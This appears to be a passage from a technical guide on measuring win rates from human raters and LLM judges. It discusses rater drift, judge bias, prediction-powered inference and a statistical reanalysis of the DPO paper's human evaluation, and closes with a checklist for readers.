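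Projects that last for weeks also need protection against drift, a gradual change in raters' standards. Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between summaries from a fixed model and human-written ones in most batches. A change in the raters' preference between these two sources would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant, apart from chance variation. About 10 to 20 percent of each rater's work also came from a shared pool of pairs, so that the researchers could keep comparing raters with one another.

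Such anchor comparisons need large batches. With 50 independent anchor judgments per batch, the researchers could reliably detect only shifts of at least 28 points between two batches. A small study gains more by collecting all its judgments within a short period and mixing the models it compares in every batch. Drift may still change the win rate, but then it can't make one model look better just because raters saw it later.

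### What papers report and what they should report

Readers often can't check any of this. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 human rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. Papers often describe the size of the work and where the raters came from, but much less often how the raters prepared for it.

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
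|---|---|
| How researchers recruited the raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Availability of the guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Studies that evaluate models report less detail than studies that build datasets, especially about recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021. However, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement when a major group of conferences introduced a checklist for authors in 2022.

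A language model extracted these details from the papers. It matched the researchers' agreed answers 79.9 percent of the time on a test set, about as often as two people matched each other, so individual figures may be somewhat off. The search selected papers that mention human annotation or evaluation in their titles or abstracts, which probably makes reporting look better than it is across the field. When a paper leaves out a detail, readers can't tell whether its researchers skipped the step.

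Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that every paper describe its raters' recruitment, number, expertise, language skills, training and pay, as well as the number of items, the number of raters per item, the guidelines and the quality checks. When judgments depend on social or personal views, they also ask for relevant background such as age and country. A win-rate study should add several details of its own:

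- the population that the raters are supposed to represent, and whether any of them supplied training data or worked on the project
- the number of judgments from each rater, the length of the sessions and the time taken per pair
- the rules for excluding raters, when the researchers chose them, how many people they removed, and the win rate with and without those people
- how the researchers assigned the order of pairs and the sides of the answers, and how often raters chose the first and the longer answer
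- the number of repeated pairs, the delay between the two showings and the rate of self-agreement

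## Adding a model judge to a small human sample

A model judge can replace human raters once a validation study has checked it, or its judgments can be combined with theirs to make the win-rate estimate more precise. Replacing the raters saves more money, but any bias in the judge then biases the win rate. Combining the two avoids that bias, but at typical agreement rates it improves precision only as much as collecting about 20 to 40 percent more human judgments would.

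### What model judges do well

Developers use model judges mainly because they cost less than human raters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed them because human preferences were expensive to collect and no simple program could assess open-ended answers. Developers now also evaluate models continuously during training, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that human ratings are too slow for this and hard to reproduce when raters disagree. A model judge can compare thousands of pairs under the same instructions, without the fatigue that affects human raters.

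Model judges are also good at ranking models that differ widely. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' rankings of 18 models with Chatbot Arena's ranking. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge and a set of difficult prompts, the rank correlation was 0.94 (1 is a perfect match).

The rankings were much less reliable for similar models. In one test, the rank correlation fell by about 25 points when the researchers kept only models whose Arena ratings were within about 40 points of each other. A 40-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 56 percent. The judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Close contests will always be harder, though, because a 5-point bias can reverse a win rate of 53 percent but not one of 80 percent.

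### Why high agreement can accompany a wrong win rate

Suppose one rater and a judge each compare the same 200 pairs. The rater chooses the new model's answer in 90 pairs, a win rate of 45 percent. The judge makes the same choice as the rater in 160 pairs, so they agree 80 percent of the time. The judge's win rate depends on how the other 40 pairs divide:

| Judge alone chose the new model | Rater alone chose the new model | Judge's win rate |
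|---|---|---|
| 0 pairs | 40 pairs | 25% |
| 20 pairs | 20 pairs | 45% |
| 30 pairs | 10 pairs | 55% |
| 40 pairs | 0 pairs | 65% |

Only an even division gives the right answer. In the third row, the judge gives a 5-point lead to a model that is 5 points behind.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's bias can be as large as its disagreement rate, in either direction, unless the true win rate is extreme. If the judge scores two models separately, the biases can point in opposite directions, so the ranking is certain to be right only if the models differ by more than twice the disagreement rate. For models that differ by one or two points, this requires agreement above 99 percent. This is the worst case, but you can't tell from the agreement rate alone how far a particular judge is from it. Gao, Liu and colleagues found that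 the judges with the best accuracy on single pairs were not always the best at ranking models.

Small changes to a judge's instructions can push its errors in one direction. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model read a few sample verdicts, then decided whether to accept answers to questions about videos. When most of the samples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate on one benchmark was 29.5 points above the human consensus, and its agreement with people didn't improve. An equally large majority of rejections had no such effect. The experiment tested verdicts on single answers, so the pattern may differ when a judge compares two answers.

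More verdicts from a biased judge only make a wrong result look more certain, as with unrepresentative raters. Arawjo (2026) warns against running any significance test on raw judge scores in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. In his simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement between the judge and people was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a judge with little random error produces very precise scores, so even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant.

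### A judge that passed validation and then failed

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the story-writing study from November 2026, also tested a model judge. The researchers combined several Llama and Qwen models, using each to rate the qualities on which it had best matched human ratings. On an earlier collection of stories, the combined judge's scores correlated at 0.644 with average human ratings, compared with about 0.51 for a previous judge. The judge then scored both stories in each of the 60 new pairs, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average score as its choice.

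| Match-up | Human votes for the reasoning model | Judge's choices for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning effort against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The 43-point difference in the last row probably overstates the bias, because it compares individual votes with a single verdict per pair. If 55 percent of readers had preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always matched the majority would have chosen that story every time. This difference in counting can't easily explain the DeepSeek result, where readers leaned towards V3 and the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. On overall preference in that match-up, the judge and the readers agreed only 30 percent of the time. Their agreement averaged 64.9 percent across the study,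 which wouldn't look alarming by itself.

The validation data help explain the failure. The earlier collection included many weak stories by Reddit users and 2023 models, so a judge could achieve a good correlation by separating strong stories from poor ones. The stories in each new pair were much closer in quality. The 0.644 was probably also too high, because the researchers used the same stories to choose the models and to measure the result.

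Style may also have contributed. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average. But sentence length hardly differed between the two DeepSeek models, so it can't explain the whole preference.

### How many human judgments it takes to check a judge

The most direct check is to have people and the judge compare the same pairs, drawn from the comparison that the paper is about, and subtract the human win rate from the judge's. Each pair counts as +1 if only the judge chose the new model, −1 if only the rater did, and 0 if they agreed. The average is the estimated bias. When the bias is small, its standard error is:

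√(disagreement rate ÷ number of human judgments)

The table shows how many independent human judgments, at one per pair, are needed for a 95 percent confidence interval of a given width.

| Agreement between judge and rater | Bias to within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 115 | 460 | 2,880 |
| 80% | 77 | 307 | 1,920 |
| 90% | 38 | 154 | 960 |
| No judge: human win rate measured directly | 96 | 384 | 2,400 |

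**At 70 percent agreement, measuring the judge's bias takes more human judgments than measuring the human win rate to the same precision.** The two take the same number at 75 percent agreement, and measuring the bias takes fewer only above that. With 200 judgments and 70 percent agreement, the estimated bias has a margin of error of 7.6 points. A validation study of that size would detect a bias of 20 points but could easily miss one of 5, which is enough to change the result of a close comparison. If the judge is unbiased, an equivalence test would need about 1,030 judgments to have 80 percent power to show that the bias is below 5 points.

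Replacement therefore saves human work mainly when one validation study covers many comparisons, which requires the judge to make the same kinds of errors in all of them. Let a be how often the judge chooses the new model when a rater does, and b how often it chooses the old model when a rater does. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that, for win rates, becomes:

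judge's win rate = a × human win rate + (1 − b) × (1 − human win rate)

A judge's a and b can differ between the models it judges, so researchers can go wrong if they estimate them once and then use them to solve the formula for the human win rate in later comparisons. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong, and measured each judge's quality as a + b − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect marking. On biology questions, one judge's quality was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. In one case, applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

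Weak judges magnify such mistakes, because the correction divides by a + b − 1. When this divisor is 0.4, a 4-point error in the judge's expected win rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected one. The human judgments used to correct a judge should therefore cover outputs from the models the study is comparing.

### Formal replacement tests

Researchers have also developed tests of whether a model can stand in for a rater. The alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items:

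1. Leave out one rater. On each item, check whether the judge or that rater agrees more with the remaining raters.
2. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the greater cost of human work.
4. Repeat for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

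At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. Their test requires the same raters to judge every item, which isn't the case in many preference studies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human judgments for each item, replaces one with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by significantly less than 10 percent.

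Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judge passed in 35 percent of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47 percent with the best prompt for each judge and dataset. In simulations with 100 items, a judge more accurate than the raters passed 88 percent of the time, and a less accurate one less than 5 percent. One dataset, of labelled photographs, had known right answers. On it, 8 of the 9 judge and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

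The test result means little when the human raters hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which corresponds to about 60 percent raw agreement when raters choose the two options equally often. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had an alpha below 0.2.

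A more basic problem for win-rate studies is that both tests measure whether the judge agrees with people on individual items, so they can pass a judge whose errors all favour one model. In the earlier example, the two models were equally good, and the judge agreed with raters 70 percent of the time but made all its errors in the new model's favour. With choices labelled by model, the human panel's alpha is 0.41. Swapping in the judge lowers it to 0.40, and the permitted loss is about 0.06. Given enough items, the judge will pass, even though its choices give the new model a 68 percent win rate instead of 50 percent. A study that uses either test should also report the judge's bias on the study's main comparison.

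### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers who keep their raters can use a method called prediction-powered inference. It assumes that the judge may be biased and uses the human judgments to remove the bias:

1. Draw a large set of pairs and have people judge a random subset of them.
2. Have the model judge every pair.
3. Calculate the judge's win rate on the pairs that people didn't judge.
4. On the pairs that people did judge, subtract the judge's win rate from the human one.
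5. Add this difference to the judge's win rate from step 3.

Suppose raters judge 200 pairs and choose the new model in 110, or 55 percent. The judge chooses it in 124 of the same pairs, or 62 percent, and agrees with the raters on 140, or 70 percent. On another 5,000 pairs, the judge's win rate is 64 percent. The corrected estimate is:

64 + (55 − 62) = 57 percent

The judge's bias cancels out because, on average, it raises both of the judge's win rates equally. But the correction has its own sampling error. At 70 percent agreement, the standard error of the 57 percent estimate is about 3.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human judgments alone, so the basic method is less precise than ignoring the judge.

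An improved version, called PPI++, gives the judge only as much weight as its accuracy justifies:

estimate = human win rate + weight × (judge's win rate on the other pairs − judge's win rate on the human-judged pairs)

The best weight is roughly the slope of a line that predicts human choices from the judge's choices. Here it is about 0.38, so the estimate is 55 + 0.38 × (64 − 62), or 55.8 percent. The standard error falls to about 3.3 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from 49.4 to 62.1 percent instead of 48.1 to 61.9. Adding the 5,000 model judgments narrows the interval about as much as adding 34 human judgments would.

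The human-judged pairs must be a random sample of the whole set. If researchers send people only the pairs on which the judge's confidence seems low, the simple formula no longer removes the bias. The sample also can't be tiny, because researchers have to estimate the weight from it. Arawjo's software for these calculations does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues used the same idea to rank several models, giving each a range of possible ranks. Ranges based only on a judge contained errors when compared with the ranking from all the human judgments. Adding a few human judgments made the ranges correct but wider, though still narrower and more accurate than ranges from those few judgments alone.

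### How much a judge can add

With unlimited model judgments, the remaining uncertainty comes from the part of human choices that the judge can't predict. If r is the correlation between the judge's choices and the human ones, the judge accounts for a share r² of their variance. The human sample is then worth at most this many times its actual size:

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

When both the judge and the raters choose each model about half the time, r is 2 × agreement − 1. The table applies the formula to a study with 200 independent human judgments. Without a judge, that study's minimum detectable difference is 9.9 points.

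| Agreement between judge and rater | Correlation | Largest gain | 200 judgments are worth | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 10% | 220 | 9.4 points |
| 70% | 0.40 | 19% | 238 | 9.1 points |
| 77% | 0.54 | 41% | 282 | 8.3 points |
| 85% | 0.70 | 96% | 392 | 7.1 points |

Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better when the judge gives one of two verdicts, people judge a random sample of pairs, and the method doesn't use the content of the prompts.

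The agreement ceiling limits the gain further. At 70 percent raw agreement between raters, a judge can agree with a single rater at most 82 percent of the time, so r² is at most 0.40. Even a perfect judge would then increase the effective size of a balanced human sample by no more than 67 percent. The limit is 43 percent at 65 percent raw agreement and 100 percent at 75 percent. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that when researchers choose which models to compare as they go, they have to keep collecting human judgments on each pair of models to estimate its win rate reliably, however accurate the judge.

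Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. For balanced choices, these values correspond to about 82 and 72 percent agreement. By this rule, a judge that agrees with raters 70 percent of the time isn't worth adding, but its judgments cost so little that some researchers may still want the 19 percent gain in effective sample size.

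Dorner and colleagues proved the best-known limit in a paper subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". A judge can at most double the value of the human sample if its agreement rate with the human verdicts is at least 50 percent but no higher than the evaluated model's score. They were concerned with new models that are better at a task than the judge. On a test with two possible answers, the judge's agreement rate is its accuracy, so the limit applies to any judge that is at least 50 percent accurate but no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

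A close win-rate study usually doesn't meet that condition. If the new model's win rate is 55 percent and the judge agrees with raters 70 percent of the time, the agreement rate is higher than the score, so the theorem doesn't apply. The formula based on r² still applies, and for balanced choices it allows the effective sample size to double only when agreement exceeds about 85 percent. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for six models on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts as the raters, and it was always less than a doubling.

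They also describe ways to exceed the limit. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could make the sample up to four times as valuable. This might happen when a strong judge evaluates a much weaker model, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Judges that report a probability instead of a firm choice also give somewhat larger gains.

Combining judges may also help. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found that single judges did not reliably predict human ratings of dialogue, and that a trained combination of several measures improved the correlation by about 30 percent. If combining judges raised a win-rate study's correlation from 0.40 to 0.52, the largest gain would increase from 19 to 37 percent.

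A model judge does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few raters. In the earlier example of 300 judgments from six raters, adding a judge with 70 percent agreement and unlimited pairs would raise the effective sample size from 121 to about 130, a gain of 7 percent instead of 19. Recruiting six more raters would raise it to 174.

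## Checking published studies: the DPO human evaluation and later examples

The human study in the 2023 DPO paper clearly shows that very random sampling makes one kind of model write worse summaries. Its better-known result, a 58 percent win rate for DPO, is less certain. That figure appears to come from 11 raters, and modest differences in their tastes would widen its confidence interval enough to include 50 percent. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 leave similar questions open.

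### What the volunteers compared

Rafailov and colleagues ran the study to test whether they could trust GPT-4 to judge Reddit summaries. Raters compared summaries from three systems with those from the same baseline, a model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) and run at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely next word.

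The three challengers were a DPO model (temperature 0.25), the supervised model that both methods started from (temperature 0.25), and the PPO model itself (temperature 1). The researchers chose them to cover good, middling and poor summaries.

The raters were 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, mostly in computer science. Each received 25 comparisons and chose the summary that better covered the most important points of the post. They could answer that they couldn't tell, but were asked to do so rarely, if at all. Only 7 of 600 judgments were ties, and the researchers left those out.

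| | DPO | Starting model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments, without ties | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Human win rate against PPO at temperature 0 | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4 win rate, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4 win rate, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement between GPT-4 (simple) and a rater | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement between GPT-4 (concise) and a rater | 67% | 79% | 85% |
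| Agreement between two raters | 65% | not measured | 87% |

The first row counts judgments, although the paper labels it "N respondents". The 272 judgments comparing DPO with PPO came from far fewer people.

### How many raters judged DPO

The paper doesn't give the number of raters for each match-up, but the totals suggest it. The researchers planned two judgments on each of 150 DPO pairs, two on each of 100 pairs for PPO at temperature 1, and one on each of 125 pairs for the starting model. That makes 300 + 200 + 125 = 625 judgments, which is exactly 25 from each of 25 volunteers.

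One volunteer finished too late for the analysis. The DPO match-up lost 25 judgments, falling from 300 to 275, and the other two lost none. If each volunteer had judged a mixture of match-ups, the missing judgments would have come from all three. Most likely, each volunteer worked on only one match-up, with 12 assigned to DPO, 8 to PPO at temperature 1 and 5 to the starting model. The DPO result would then come from 11 raters.

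The paper does not report this, so it is an inference. A published screenshot of the survey supports it. The form's title contains a group number and a code that decodes to text beginning "dpo_temp0", so each form seems to have been specific to one match-up.

### The interval around 58 percent

The paper gives no confidence intervals. The table shows several for DPO's 58 percent, calculated from the published figures.

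| What the interval allows for | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Chance in 272 independent judgments | 52.1% to 63.9% |
| Chance, and pairs judged twice | 51.4% to 64.6% |
| The same, with a rater correlation of 0.025 | 50.0% to 66.0% |
| The same, with a rater correlation of 0.10 | 47% to 69% |

Having most pairs judged twice has little effect on the precision of the win rate in the DPO human evaluation. One rater was missing, so about 125 pairs had two judgments and 25 had one. Agreement of 65 percent at a 58 percent win rate implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two judgments of the same pair. This makes the variance of the win rate about a quarter higher than it would be if all the judgments were independent.

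The raters matter more because each gave 25 judgments. A rater correlation of 0.025 would mean that their personal win rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so roughly a third of raters would prefer DPO less than 50 or more than 66 percent of the time. Readers in the story-writing study differed more, with a correlation of about 0.10, although tastes in fiction may vary more than tastes in summaries. With only 11 raters, the 95 percent interval should also use a multiplier of 2.23 instead of 1.96, and then a correlation of 0.008 is enough for it to reach 50 percent.

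Rafailov and colleagues didn't publish each rater's win rate, and those figures would have only partly shown how much the raters differed. Chance alone moves a win rate based on 25 judgments by about 10 points, which would hide real differences of 8 points between raters.

The study was also slightly too small to reliably detect a difference of the size it found. The observed margin was 8 points, and the minimum detectable difference was about 9.5 points after allowing for the pairs judged twice. A rater correlation of 0.03 would raise that minimum to about 12.

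A 58 percent win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.32 if DPO's advantage is the same on every post. If the gap varies across posts as much as 65 percent rater agreement implies, the average gap is about 0.46, and the win-rate interval of 51.4 to 64.6 percent corresponds to average gaps of 0.08 to 0.86. Even without differences between raters, the data are therefore consistent with anything from a negligible advantage to a substantial one.

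The same 24 volunteers would have given a more precise result if each had judged all three match-ups, with a new pair for every judgment. Each would then have made about 11 of the 275 DPO judgments, and at a rater correlation of 0.03, the interval would have run from about 51 to 65 percent instead of 50 to 66.

### The other two match-ups

These volunteers clearly preferred PPO's summaries at temperature 0 to its summaries at temperature 1. The Wilson interval for the temperature 1 win rate is about 12 to 23 percent. Allowing for the repeated pairs, a rater correlation of 0.10 and a panel of only eight people widens the interval to about 5 to 30 percent, which is still far below 50 percent.

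The starting model's 43 percent win rate against PPO is inconclusive. Treating its 122 judgments as independent gives an interval of about 34 to 52 percent, and they probably came from only five people. The human data therefore don't show that PPO improved on the model it started from, although GPT-4 preferred PPO by about two to one or more.

These intervals don't measure how other people would choose. Computer science students may look for different things in a summary than people who write or read Reddit posts about relationships.

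### Whether the study validated GPT-4

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, so they used it for their main summarization results. In the DPO match-up, GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with people 67 percent of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 65 percent of the time.

The 65 percent comes from only about 125 pairs, so its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 57 to 73 percent. A rough calculation that accounts for both agreement rates using the same pairs gives an interval of −7 to +11 points for the difference between them. The data are consistent with the claim, but also with GPT-4 agreeing with a rater noticeably less or more often than another rater would. Given the uncertainty in the 65 percent, the agreement ceiling could be anywhere from 57 to 84 percent, so GPT-4 may have been close to the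 best possible judge or well short of it.

Agreement was much higher for PPO at temperature 1. GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time, and two raters agreed with each other 87 percent of the time. But a judge that always chose the temperature 0 summary would have agreed with people 83 percent of the time, only 2 points less than GPT-4.

Agreement rates can miss a bias that shows up in win rates. The simple prompt asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 then favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they wrote a second prompt that also asked for concision. The second prompt raised DPO's win rate from 47 to 54 percent, which reversed the winner. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 picked the model that people liked less, yet it agreed with individual raters more often (70 percent against 67).

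If GPT-4 judged the same pairs as the volunteers, and we ignore differences between raters, we can estimate its bias from the published figures. GPT-4 understated DPO's win rate by 11 points with the simple prompt (interval about 4 to 18) and by 4 points with the concise prompt (interval from 12 points too low to 4 too high). The improvement is encouraging, but the researchers chose the concise prompt partly because its win rates were closer to these same human results, and they had no separate human sample to confirm the choice.

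The concise prompt did worse on the starting model. GPT-4 chose that model in 32 percent of pairs and people chose it in 43 percent, a difference of 11 points with an interval of about 3 to 19. Agreement was higher than for DPO, at 79 percent compared with 67, but the disagreements went mostly one way. Only the rater chose the starting model on about 16 percent of pairs, and only GPT-4 did on about 5 percent.

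GPT-4 chose PPO at temperature 0 more often than people did in all three match-ups, with both prompts. If the same bias affected the paper's main results, it would have made PPO look better than it was, so it probably didn't cause DPO's advantage. But it could have exaggerated how much PPO improved on the starting model.

### Later studies

The DPO study has become a precedent for later work. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* compares its own survey to what it calls DPO's 24-sample study, where 24 is the number of raters, not judgments. The paper tests COALA, which trains a small added network and leaves the language model unchanged.

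Three other papers test variations on DPO or new data for it. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) adds scores for the structure and uncertainty of an answer's reasoning. *MaPPO* (2025) uses a reward model's scores to adjust how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected answer. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares a baseline with models trained on newly built data, with and without DPO.

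The last column of the table is calculated from the published sample sizes, for 80 percent power.

| Study | Judgments | Raters | Agreement | Uncertainty reported | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO against PPO | 272 on 150 pairs | 11 (inferred) | 65% | None | 9.5 points |
| *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* | 2,675 four-way choices on 25 questions, for each of two datasets | 107 | None given with the results | 95% intervals, with 107 as the sample size | About 22 points between two methods' shares, with the same sample size |
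| Abas and colleagues | 200 items per task, two raters each | 2 | Kappa 0.63 to 0.71 | p-values | 9.9 points against the baseline, 14 between two methods |
| *MaPPO* | 5,000 on 1,000 prompts | 5 per prompt, total not given with the results | None given with the results | 95% interval, with 1,000 as the sample size | 4.4 points, for majority votes |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | 1,350 on 450 pairs, in three comparisons | 3 | Kappa 0.142 | Test on the majority choice for each prompt | At least 11 points per comparison |

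Except in the COALA row, these minimums leave out differences between raters, so they are too optimistic for studies with only a few.

The uncertainty in the COALA survey's results depends on how many choices are counted as independent. Participants chose the best of four answers to each question, so random choices would give each method 25 percent. On educational questions, COALA won 39.1 percent and DPO 28.8 percent. The paper's intervals for these two shares overlap, and it bases its claim of significance on comparisons with the two weaker methods. COALA's lead of 10.3 points over DPO has an interval of about −5 to 26 points if the survey is treated as 107 choices, but about 7 to 13 points if all 2,675 choices are treated as independent.

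Both calculations are wrong, because the first ignores that each person answered 25 questions and the second ignores that everyone answered the same 25. In the six published examples that give both figures, COALA's lead ranged from −8.5 points, on a question about the most valuable work of art, to 55.1 points, on one about surrealism. If the remaining questions vary as much, an interval based on 25 questions would run from about 1 to 19 points. Adding another hundred questions would narrow that interval, but recruiting another hundred people would hardly change it.

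Abas and colleagues compared each of their models with the same baseline, which makes small differences between the models hard to detect. On summaries, TUR-DPO won 64.1 percent of human comparisons and ordinary DPO won 60.5 percent. With 200 items per model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 3.6-point difference runs from roughly −6 to 13 points, although judging both models on the same items would narrow it somewhat.

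The paper reports a p-value of 0.4 percent for this advantage without specifying whether the test used human or model-judge verdicts, both of which show a gap of 3.6 points. The test probably used the model judge's verdicts, because 200 human verdicts could hardly give so low a value. Even if the two models' results differed on only seven items, all in TUR-DPO's favour, an exact test would give 1.6 percent. A win rate of 64.1 percent is also impossible with exactly 200 verdicts, since 128 wins make 64.0 percent and 129 make 64.5. Dropping ties would explain the figure, but the sample would then be smaller than 200.

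*MaPPO* has the largest sample in the table and a clearly significant result. Five raters judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the new method won the majority vote on 59.4 percent of them, with an interval of 56.4 to 62.4. DPO's 58 percent counts single judgments, so the two figures aren't comparable. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, a 55 percent win rate in single judgments would produce a 59.4 percent win rate in majority votes of five. GPT-4.1 preferred the new method 52.9 percent of the time, with an interval of about 49 to 56, so the gap between the judge and individual raters may be smaller than the gap between 52.9 and 59.4 percent.

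Readers also need the total number of raters to interpret *MaPPO*'s interval. If ten people had split the 5,000 judgments, with a rater correlation of 0.03, their judgments would carry no more information than about 333 independent ones, and the smallest margin the study could reliably detect would be about 7.7 points. With several hundred raters, the published interval would be nearly right.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* handles repeated judgments well. Three people judged every pair, and the researchers reduced their choices to one majority verdict per prompt before testing for significance, so they didn't count the same answers three times. But the test doesn't show how other people would choose. All three raters were team leads on the project and had supplied the test prompts. When they compared the two most similar models, their kappa was 0.036, so their agreement was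 barely above chance.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), another recent study, makes cautious claims from a small sample. Three people and four model judges compared answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning. The human majority favoured the trained model on 76 pairs and the original on 61, with 13 ties. Excluding ties, the trained model's win rate was 55.5 percent, with an interval of about 47 to 64 percent. The model judges' majority favoured the trained model by 95 to 35, or 73 percent.

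The researchers say their human comparison is a supplementary check, not a statistically powered evaluation. They are right, because the human votes don't establish an improvement. The comparison does show that the model judges gave more favorable verdicts than the people did. Counting ties as half a win, the human and model majorities differ by 15 points, more than chance would easily produce in 150 pairs.

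### A checklist for readers

1. Find the number of judgments behind the main claim, and don't confuse it with the number of people or prompts. For a quick margin of error in percentage points, divide 100 by the square root of the number of independent judgments. For 272 judgments, that gives about 6 points.
2. Work out how many raters judged that particular comparison. If the paper gives only a total, divide the judgments by each person's workload. With fewer than about ten raters, treat a narrow interval with suspicion.
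3. See whether several people judged the same pairs and whether the analysis allowed for it.
4. Check that the percentages are possible for the stated sample. If they aren't, look for dropped ties or missing judgments.
5. Find out whether the win rate counts single judgments or majority votes, since voting can turn 55 percent into 59.
6. When two models each faced a third, look for an interval on the difference between them. Two separate results against the third model are not enough.
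7. If the human study is there to validate a model judge, compare the two win rates on the same pairs as well as the agreement. Check whether the researchers chose the judge's prompt using the same human data.
8. Ask whether the raters resemble the model's intended users, and whether any of them helped to build the model or its data.
9. Before reading a non-significant result as a tie, look up the minimum detectable difference.
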